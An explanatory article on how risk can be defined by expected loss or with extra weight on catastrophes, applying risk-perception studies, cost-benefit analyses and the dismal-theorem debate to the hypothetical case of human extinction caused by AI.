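# Expected-value and catastrophe-weighted definitions of risk for an unprecedented AI disaster

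## Two meanings of risk and a hazard with no record

An AI disaster is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm on a very large scale. People might cause one deliberately, for example by using an AI system to design a pathogen, or a system might act in ways that its makers did not intend and cannot stop. The most extreme case is human extinction, which researchers count as an existential catastrophe, a term that also covers a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. No such disaster has ever happened, but governments, companies and researchers still have to decide how much effort to put into preventing one, so they need a way to express how large the risk is.

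For most dangers, analysts can begin with a frequency record, which is a count of past events of one kind over a known exposure, such as road deaths per year or accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). An insurer estimating how many drivers will die next year, for example, looks at how many died in each of the past ten. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because it has no such record. Anyone stating the risk must get a probability from another source, and must also decide what to do with it, because people use the word "risk" for different quantities.

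On the expected-value definition, the size of a risk is its expected loss. An analyst calculates this by multiplying the harm in each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A catastrophe-weighted definition counts one very large loss for more than many small losses with the same expected total. Suppose that one activity is certain to kill one person and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand. Both carry one expected death, so they are equal risks on the expected-value definition, but the second is the larger risk on a catastrophe-weighted definition. The choice of definition hardly matters for ladders and swimming pools, which kill people one at a time, but it matters a great deal for nuclear power, large dams and AI.

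### Four uses of the word

In everyday and technical speech "risk" is looser still. Often it means only the probability of harm, as when a surgeon mentions a 2% risk of infection and leaves the severity unstated. The Stanford engineer Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, allows this use: risk can simply be the probability that a system fails within a given time. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, the authors start instead from expected loss. They multiply an event's yearly probability by its damage, so that a risk with damage in euros comes out in euros per year. Other analysts keep probability and severity side by side without multiplying them. A safety officer who files a hazard under "unlikely, severe" does this roughly, and Paté-Cornell does it exactly when she describes a risk by the whole probability distribution of its outcomes.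 (Legislators have added definitions of their own.)

The most influential technical definition came from two American engineering consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer fills one row of a table, and each row is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures its damage. The risk is the full set of rows:

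R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 2014) calls this a working definition with many applications, especially in the nuclear industry and at its American regulator.

An invented example shows what the triplet preserves. Chemical plant A has leaky valves that kill ten people every year. Plant B kills nobody in an ordinary year, but each year its storage tank has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting and killing 100,000 people in the city next door.

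| Use of "risk" | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm in a year | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss | 10 deaths a year | 10 deaths a year |
| Probability and severity, unmultiplied | certain; 10 deaths | 1 in 10,000; 100,000 deaths |
| Triplet | (valves leak, 1, 10 deaths) | (tank bursts, 1 in 10,000, 100,000 deaths) |

Plant A is ten thousand times riskier than plant B if risk means the probability of harm, but the two are equally risky if it means expected loss. Yet over fifty years plant A will kill 500 people, while plant B has a 99.5% chance of killing no one and a 0.5% chance of destroying a city. A manager who knows only the figure "10 deaths a year" cannot tell which plant she runs, or whether to spend money on valves or on moving the tank. The scenario column also helps her choose precautions. If half the danger at plant B comes from corrosion and half from earthquakes,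 the table has two rows with the same probability and the same damage, but regular inspection of the tank will reduce only the danger from corrosion.

Kaplan and Garrick therefore rejected the formula "probability times consequence" as misleading and proposed "probability and consequence". They pointed out that multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". The psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) made a similar point in *Facts vs. Fears*. One takeoff or landing in an airliner shortens a passenger's life expectancy by an average of 15 minutes, but no passenger loses 15 minutes, because passengers either land safely or, almost certainly, lose far more.

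If the table's rows are sorted by damage and the probabilities are added from the worst row upward, the running total at each row gives the chance of damage at least that great. Kaplan and Garrick called the plot of these totals against damage a risk curve. When the damage is deaths and the vertical axis shows yearly frequency, engineers call it an FN curve. Under this definition the curve itself is the risk, and the expected loss is only the mean of the curve. Kaplan and Garrick admitted that curves can cross. If plant A's curve lies above plant B's for accidents with up to ten deaths and below it for anything larger, neither plant has the bigger risk outright. Ranking them requires reducing each curve to a single number, which loses information. Multiplying each row's probability by its damage and adding the results gives the expected loss, while giving the worst rows extra weight before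 adding gives a catastrophe-weighted figure. The triplet is thus compatible with either definition, and the dispute is over how to summarize a table that both sides could accept.

Kaplan and Garrick reserved the word "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and used "probability" for a degree of confidence, so their scheme can assign a probability to an event that has never happened or cannot be repeated. They fixed the scale with a lottery. Someone who gives an event probability 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. An analyst who is unsure of a frequency can draw a family of curves instead of one and state, for instance, that she is 90% confident that the true frequency lies below a given curve.

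Risk therefore depends on what the observer knows. A man who doesn't know that somebody has put a rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching for his letters. Kaplan and Garrick still held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk. That seems fair for a turbine with a long service history, but it is optimistic where evidence is thin, because their method, Bayes' theorem, starts from a prior probability that the analyst has to supply, and with few data the result stays close to that prior.

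### The ratings study

The idea that experts and the public mean different things by "risk" owes much to *Rating the Risks* (1979). Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked three groups of lay people (members of the League of Women Voters, college students, and members of a service organisation named the Active Club) and a panel of experts in risk assessment to order 30 activities and technologies by risk. Each participant gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest item.

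The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first for risk, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky than the lay groups did, and judged surgery, swimming, X-rays and ordinary electric power riskier.

The researchers then asked whether people who rate risk are simply estimating deaths. They compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths in the United States, which they found for 25 of the 30 items. The correlation with annual deaths was 0.92 for the experts' average ratings, 0.62 for the League members', 0.56 for the Active Club's and 0.50 for the students', where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Squaring these correlations shows that annual deaths account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings and between 25% and 38% in the lay groups'. The researchers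 concluded that experts equated risk with annual fatalities, while lay people meant something more by it.

One place they looked for it was a set of nine qualities, including dread, familiarity, control and whether people take the risk by choice. Laypeople's risk ratings correlated closely with dread and with how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every undesirable quality. The experts' ratings did not correlate with any of the nine.

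The other was the potential for disaster. Lay respondents estimated the deaths from each item in an average year and gave a "disaster multiplier", the number by which to multiply those deaths if next year were disastrous. A person who expected 20 nuclear deaths in an average year and gave a multiplier of 500 was in effect predicting 10,000 in a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents in effect predicted more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter predicted at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and beside the densest population, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. That figure leaves out cancers that appear years later, which some respondents may have had in mind. The official odds against such an accident in the coming year, with 100 reactors running, were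 about 2,000,000 to 1.

*Rating the Risks* suggests that disaster potential explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's rated risk and its death figures. Disaster potential could explain little of the gap for most of the other items, because few of them produce disasters.

### What the ratings can and cannot separate

A nuclear accident with 3,300 deaths and annual odds of 2,000,000 to 1 against it adds 0.00165 expected deaths a year, or one death in about 600 years. If the toll were 100,000 at the same odds, the accident would still add only one expected death every 20 years, compared with the roughly 50,000 Americans who died on the roads each year at the time. On the expected-value definition, the dispute about the size of the worst accident therefore hardly matters as long as everyone accepts the official odds.

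In questionnaire studies that Slovic and colleagues summarised, opponents of nuclear power thought a serious reactor accident was likely within their lifetime and could kill hundreds of thousands of people. One accident with 100,000 deaths every fifty years comes to 2,000 expected deaths a year, enough to make nuclear power a large risk by the experts' own measure. A high rating might therefore come from a catastrophe-weighted definition of risk, or from the ordinary expected-value definition combined with more pessimistic beliefs about accidents. Asking people about deaths in an average year does not settle which, because many would take that to mean a typical year, which has no disaster.

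Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, ran regressions on average ratings from a larger survey by the same psychologists, using 84 of the 90 hazards that 175 people had rated. Perceived risk rose with the number of deaths respondents expected, and only a perceived threat to future generations had a stronger effect. Dread was unrelated to expected deaths. Catastrophic potential strongly affected the perceived risk of technologies but not that of consumer products and activities, perhaps only because products and activities vary little in that respect. Perceived risk was also lower for things that gave people pleasure, which suggests that they had already subtracted some of the benefit. Lay people in this survey were evidently counting deaths, among other things. Their ratings are a poor guide to how much extra weight they would give a catastrophe if asked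 about that alone.

The experts' side of the comparison has a weakness too. The annual death figures for handguns and commercial aviation came from counts of known victims, but those for nuclear and fossil-fuel power stations came from what the psychologists called "uncertain inferences about incompletely understood processes". A year later, Slovic and colleagues wrote that reactors were so new, and serious accidents so improbable, that accurate estimates could not come from observation, only from mathematical models and subjective judgment. When the experts' low rating of nuclear power matched the technical estimate, therefore, they were agreeing with a model that other experts had built, which does not show that the model was right. For most of the other hazards, the past death count and the expected number of deaths are nearly the same, so ratings that correlate with one also correlate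 with the other. The study therefore cannot show whether the experts were calculating expected deaths or remembering the statistics, and these habits would lead to very different ratings for a new hazard.

The panel was also small, with only 15 experts of mixed backgrounds, as *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) noted. Fifteen people cannot represent experts in general, however closely their average matches the death tables. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed all nine studies comparing the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. It also found methodological weaknesses in the early studies and confounding social factors in the later ones. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004)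 reported that none of the nine had matched experts and lay people for age, education, sex or culture, all of which affect how people see risk. Most of the studies had not checked participants' answers against the facts.

Later tests that did check accuracy partly favored the experts. Wright and colleagues found insurance underwriters modestly more accurate than university students, though both groups tended to make the same overestimates. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish army helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees of the same sex, nationality and schooling, who averaged 55. Both groups rated 13 kinds of flying incident, from bird strikes to a broken tail rotor shaft, and the experienced pilots' ratings were closer to the true relative frequencies.

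These pilots were unusually well informed about accidents. After each one, a committee visited the site, determined how much the pilot, the equipment and the maintenance crew were each to blame, and sent a report to every unit. This fits a framework by Fergus Bolger and George Wright that Thomson and colleagues relied on. Under that framework, experts judge well when the task resembles their daily work and they get usable feedback. When both are missing, there is no reason to expect them to do better than novices.

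So there is only weak evidence that experts as a group use "risk" to mean expected deaths while the public means something else. Either way, the two definitions differ, and anyone, expert or not, can hold either.

### Why extinction caused by AI is a hard case for both

Calculating expected deaths requires a probability. For a reactor, an analyst can estimate one from the three kinds of information that Kaplan and Garrick listed: general engineering knowledge, the history of the plant, and the history of similar plants. For human extinction by AI, there are no past events and no similar cases, such as other civilisations that built such systems and either survived or died out, so the estimate has to rest almost entirely on general knowledge. An analyst who relied only on annual deaths would put the risk at zero every year until the extinction happened.

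The disaster multiplier has the same problem, since any multiple of zero is zero. Catastrophe-weighted definitions in general do not, and the size of the worst case is not in dispute, because it would include everyone. But these definitions still apply their extra weight to a probability, and nobody has been able to get that probability by counting past events.

Experience would normally improve that estimate. After a crash, the Turkish pilots read the report and adjusted their views. An extinction would settle the question, but nobody would be left to investigate it or learn from it. Smaller AI accidents can still be informative to the extent that they resemble an extinction-level one.

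Even that learning is harder when the systems keep changing. Thomson and colleagues argued that people can still learn from rare aviation accidents because their probabilities are stable: the chance of a hydraulic failure is likely to stay much the same over long periods, so engineers can learn a lot from a few thorough investigations. AI developers replace their leading systems with more capable ones every few months. A year without disaster is some evidence about the systems in use that year, but weaker evidence about their successors, which may be able to do things no earlier system could.

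Critics of reactor safety analysis used to object that the dangerous scenario was the one nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category for "other" scenarios to the table and estimating its probability from the fact that none had yet occurred in all the years of operation. That probability falls as reactors of a settled design accumulate more years without such an event. A similar estimate for AI may have to rise again with each new generation of systems, because each brings possibilities that earlier years of operation did not test.

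An analyst can still fill in the table. Kaplan and Garrick thought probability exists precisely for cases where data are scarce, since a person who lacks frequencies can still state how confident she is. For extinction caused by AI, the damage column would show more than eight billion deaths, and the probability would be someone's judgment.

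## Measuring the risk by expected deaths

Once an analyst has a probability for human extinction, wherever it came from, she needs only one multiplication to turn it into an expected loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI might end civilisation, gives the general formula. If C is the catastrophe and L is the loss, then

E[L] = P(C) × E[L | C].

The left side is the expected loss, P(C) is the probability of the catastrophe, and the last term is the average loss if it happens. For a reactor accident, the last term is hard to estimate because the toll might be ten people or ten thousand. For extinction, it is the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion. Smaller AI disasters would add to the expected deaths, so the expected deaths from extinction are a lower bound on the total from AI.

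Banerjee and Raju (2026) define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system over a stated period. Their paper, *CENTRY*, presents a design for software that monitors AI systems in operation. They acknowledge that the software cannot observe the harms or their probabilities, so it has to infer proxies for them from the system's behavior.

### From a probability to a yearly toll

Suppose someone gives extinction by AI a 1% chance over the next century and spreads it evenly. That is 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 820,000 expected deaths a year. A 10% chance within ten years takes a little more care. Extinction can happen only once, so the yearly probability p has to satisfy (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9, which makes p about 1.05% and gives about 86 million expected deaths in the first year. (Dividing 10% by ten gives 82 million, the average over the decade. Later years contribute less because humanity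 may already be gone.)

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Extinction, which would kill 8.2 billion people, would account for as many expected deaths if its probability were about 1.5 in 10,000 a year, or roughly 1.5% over a century.

| Probability of extinction | Yearly probability | Expected deaths in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million over a century | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
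| 1 in 10,000 over a century | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| 1% over a century | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 |
| 1.5% over a century | 1.5 in 10,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10% over a century | 1 in 950 | 8.6 million |
| 10% over ten years | 1 in 95 | 86 million |

One reason to compare hazards by expected deaths is that they are the sum of everybody's individual chances of dying. If extinction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, each of 8.2 billion people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in it, and those chances add up to 820,000 expected deaths. When two hazards have equal expected deaths, the average person is equally likely to die from either, whether the victims die together or separately. This argument applies even to an event that can happen only once, whereas the usual defence of expected value, that good and bad luck even out over many trials, does not.

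The measure also gives every death equal weight. The death of a single cyclist in a traffic accident counts as much as any one of the billions of deaths in an extinction. People who give large losses extra weight have reasons to, but they have to accept that this makes the cyclist's death count for relatively less.

Measuring risk by expected deaths also keeps decisions consistent. If one government office spends $50 million to prevent an expected death and another spends $5 million, moving $50 million from the first to the second saves nine more lives at no extra cost. Officials can find such mismatches only if both offices count the same thing. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, defended expected deaths on similar grounds when physicists were debating whether experiments at a new American particle collider could destroy the Earth. It argued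 that deaths are a fair measure of safety because they match the trade-offs implicit in judgments most people already accept. It added that an experiment's benefits might justify a risk but could never make the risk negligible.

At the higher probabilities in the table, the choice between definitions of risk matters very little. Someone who believes in a 10% chance within ten years must rank AI above all current causes of death combined, which kill around 60 million people a year, so giving catastrophe extra weight cannot raise its rank. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million per century gets 82 expected deaths a year, about a millionth of the first person's figure. The gap comes from their disagreement about the probability, and few weightings would close it. The weighting matters most at the low probabilities near the top of the table, where someone who counts only expected deaths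 would treat extinction as a minor hazard, but someone who gives catastrophe extra weight might not.

The same arithmetic applies to reductions in risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used it in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), explaining why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He wrote that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He means 0.1 percentage points, for instance a fall from 5% to 4.9%. (Cutting a 5% risk by one thousandth would save only 410,000 lives in expectation.) The calculation relies on a supposed 0.1-point reduction but does not require a figure for the total risk, on which Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

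### Cost-benefit studies that count only people now alive

Economists use the value of a statistical life to compare expected deaths with money. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies use figures of about this size when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

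In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the method to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, they combine to 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. If a disaster killed five billion out of at most nine billion people, the average American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though their own figure of 41,000 road deaths a year among 330 million people makes it closer to eight.

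Shulman and Thornley then considered a package of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety. They estimated that it would cost under $400 billion over a decade and assumed that it would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assumed that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discounted it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. With the assumptions they consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are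 more than twenty times the cost.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of possible worlds that fit the evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the claim rests on intuition. On their cautious assumptions, the package's costs exceed its benefits if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points. The result also provides little information about AI in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the spending, and Shulman and Thornley do not estimate how much of the benefit comes from that portion.

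Shulman and Thornley also have an argument for the pandemic measures that does not depend on the probability of an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 occur about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly probability from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Shulman and Thornley still have to judge whether the measures would cut the probability by one-fifth, which they think is easily achievable. But the starting figure of 1% comes from past pandemics, and there is no comparable history of AI disasters to support the AI part of the budget.

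In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's American output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in 2020 in response to COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people at risk.

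In his main case, there is a single 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. He places no value on future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows any of these inputs, so Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and almost always zero in the rest.

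Jones's rule of thumb for when to spend nothing is based on the product of three numbers: the share of the removable risk that one year's output would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives exposed to the removable risk, measured in years of output. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar of spending isn't worthwhile. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With an initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, it falls to 0.3. A tenfold disagreement about the probability can therefore change the recommended spending from a sixth of a country's output to nothing.

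These studies address how much to spend on safety, assuming that AI is coming anyway. Earlier, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much risk is worth accepting for AI's benefits. He supposed that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use, though he describes his risk figures as "completely made up". An American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them compared with staying alive. On these assumptions, society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

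How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, at a one-in-three chance of extinction, or about 2.7 billion expected deaths in today's population. If extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, it should not start at all under either assumption. However, Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also lengthens lives, because the benefit then comes in the same units as the loss. Two people who agree on the expected deaths may therefore still disagree about whether to build the technology.

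### When the expected loss has no upper limit

Expected deaths among people now alive cannot exceed 8.2 billion, so the measure is always finite. When economists measure harm as lost welfare instead, the expected loss can be infinite. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008), with a result he named the dismal theorem.

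1. Poorer people gain more from an extra unit of consumption. In a standard model its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a person whose consumption falls to a tenth values an extra unit 100 times as much.

2. Set today's consumption at 1 and write future consumption as C = e^Y. A large negative Y means ruin. Someone today would give up the following amount for one guaranteed unit of future consumption, where f(y) is the probability density of Y and β is a discount for time:

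   E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy.

   The amount is large when terrible futures are likely, because a guaranteed unit would then be precious.

3. Suppose that Y follows a normal bell curve and that everybody knows how wide the curve is. As y falls towards minus infinity, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, but the bell curve shrinks faster still. The total is finite.

4. In practice nobody knows the width. An analyst has to infer it from a limited number of observations and average over all the widths that might be correct. Averaging many bell curves, a few of them very wide, produces a curve called Student's t, which looks almost the same in the middle but has "fat tails". Its tails shrink only as a power of y.

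5. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the total is now infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes it thin enough.

Weitzman did not believe that anyone would pay an infinite sum, so he put a floor under consumption, at a level that depends on the value society places on its own survival. He proved that E[M] grows without limit as that value rises. With η = 2 and a value of 100 years' consumption per person, roughly what people place on their own lives, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit there is worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today. With a value of 1,000 years' consumption per person, the floor is 0.1% and an extra unit is worth about a million times what it is worth today. Nobody can measure the value of society's survival, and changing it tenfold changes the weight of the worst case a hundredfold.

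The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. He explained these conditions with a simpler model in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). In that model, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail, and α is the aversion to risk (Weitzman's η). Expected utility is finite whenever α is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but not with α = 3.5 and k = 1. A fat tail therefore makes expected utility infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk.

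Nordhaus also criticized the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, Weitzman's kind of utility function implies that the world should pay whether the probability is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny chances of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus preferred to treat zero consumption as extremely but finitely bad. He also noted that the theorem leaves out policy choices. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, their impacts would be equally bad whatever a government did, so they would not affect its decision.

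Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see how fat real tails are. With a tail like the one he found, Weitzman's infinity would require a risk aversion of at least 4, which Nordhaus thought was higher than people normally show. The data are reasonable evidence about wars and commodity crashes but poor evidence about extinction, because every country in them still had inhabitants at the end of its collapse. Nordhaus himself listed "robotic enslavement" and asteroids among the possibilities that justify careful attention to the tails.

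Weitzman had answered the first version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove, for example by cutting off the tail or changing the utility function. But he argued, it seems rightly, that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst makes the cut, and that there is little evidence to guide that choice. Counting deaths provides a natural cut-off, the number of people alive, but it gives no value to anything else that extinction would destroy.

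### Counting future generations

Her largest omission is the people who would have been born later. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, contrasts two views on whether their absence is a loss. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing, so extinction is terrible because it kills the living. On the total view, extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed.

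On the total view, the sum can become so large that future lives outweigh everything else. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and Leigh cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for each of them, or 10²⁹ in total. An economist might shrink this number by discounting future lives, as she would future income. But at 5% a year, as Leigh points out, one life today outweighs eight billion lives five hundred years from now, which few people would accept.

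Jones found that counting even one future generation raised the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. This assumes that the generation is the size of today's population and that each life is worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not fully adopt the total view, because the argument "overshoots". It would justify paying researchers to abandon technologies that pose only very small risks, building sealed colonies to restart civilisation, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Voters would throw out a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley argue that policy based on cost-benefit analysis for the present generation would reduce the risk by almost as much, and that voters would accept it.

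The enormous totals are also open to a mathematical objection. People who think the future is astronomically valuable often think extinction is quite likely too, but these beliefs conflict if the risk stays high, because the expected future is then short. If the risk is 20% in this century and in every later one, humanity survives this century with probability 0.8, the next as well with probability 0.64, and so on, so the expected number of completed centuries is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the sum to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, a gain of one century. With a risk of 1% per century, the total would rise from 99 to 100, which is the same gain.

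At the present birth rate, about 13 billion people are born in a century, which is more than are alive today but far fewer than 10²⁹. A higher estimate of the risk also lowers the value of each percentage point removed. Cutting this century's risk by one point adds one century to humanity's expected future if the risk is 1% per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

The larger figures depend on the assumption that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall to almost nothing and stay there. There is little evidence for this assumption about the very distant future. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, surviving this century would be worth a million centuries. A 50% chance of lasting another billion years would require an average risk below about 1 in 14 million per century. The largest totals also assume that people will have enough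 children to fill all the available space, which current birth rates do not suggest.

Still, someone who gives the safe future only a 1% chance must count 10,000 expected centuries (1% of a million). The stakes are enormous again, but they now depend on a scenario that this person considers unlikely.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Suppose 10²⁹ people could live in the future and a project lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰. The project saves a billion lives in expectation, so it has a higher expected value than a vaccine that is certain to save 900 million people, even though the project will almost certainly achieve nothing. Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, so anyone could win any argument about priorities by describing a large enough future. Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value this far "fanaticism".

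Some writers on catastrophe go further and treat the harm as infinite. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) does so on the grounds that ruin is permanent, and concludes that cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. But any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a policy with a 50% chance of ruin has the same expected loss as one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. A government could not use the calculation to choose between them. Since hardly anything has a probability of exactly zero, the calculation might not help with any choice.

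The philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore probabilities below some very small threshold. This deals with the vaccine case, but it makes decisions depend on how people divide up a risk. If the threshold is one in a billion and a factory has ten thousand separate defects, each with a one in two billion chance of destroying a town, the owner can ignore each defect, although together they give a chance of about one in 200,000.

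Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that the difficulty also arises for theories other than expected value. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of life. She swaps it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 10,000 of them she has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise die at once. She can accept this outcome, which seems reckless. She can refuse one of the swaps and turn down a vast gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, which seems timid. Or she can prefer each ticket to the one before while preferring the first to the last, which is inconsistent. Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects implies one of these three responses. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, arguing that the alternatives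 are even harder to believe.

The problem arises only if the stakes can keep growing. They cannot for an analyst who counts only people now alive, so a risk reduction of 1 in 10²⁰ is worth less than a billionth of a life to her. A 1% chance of extinction over a century is also not tiny in the relevant sense. It comes to about 1 in 10,000 a year, and Shulman and Thornley note that researchers often use risk reductions of this size when they measure what people will pay for their own safety.

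## Giving catastrophes more weight than their expected deaths

Suppose that human extinction has a 1-in-8.2-million chance each year. That comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year, so on the expected-value definition the risk is equal to that of an activity that kills 1,000 people a year one at a time. Many people would still call the extinction risk worse. Engineers, economists and philosophers have proposed several ways of giving it extra weight. One doubles its weight, and another multiplies it by 8.2 billion.

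### Raising deaths to a power

The simplest method is to set the harm of an accident that kills d people at d^γ instead of d. The expected harm is then the sum of each possible accident's probability times d^γ. A γ of 1 gives expected deaths. With a higher γ, each extra death in the same accident adds more harm than the one before it. If γ is 2, for instance, an accident that kills ten people is as bad as 100 accidents that kill one person each.

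The 1,000 single deaths count as 1,000 units of harm for any value of γ, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The extinction risk counts as (8.2 billion)^γ ÷ 8.2 million units, which is (8.2 billion)^(γ − 1) times as much as the single deaths.

| Power γ | Extinction risk compared with 1,000 single deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 | equal |
| 1.1 | 9.8 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 96 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 91,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 8.2 billion to 1 |

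Each increase of 0.1 in the power makes the extinction risk about ten times heavier. The same increase has much less effect on ordinary accidents. Going from 1.1 to 1.2, for example, makes an accident with 100 deaths only 1.6 times heavier. An analyst who chose the power by studying train crashes and factory explosions could therefore misjudge the weight of extinction by a factor of ten or a hundred without noticing.

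The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three environmental problems, an example that Rheinberger and Treich (2016) discuss in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because he thinks that losing two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by the probability also puts the first problem ahead, with scores of about 9,100, 660 and 580.

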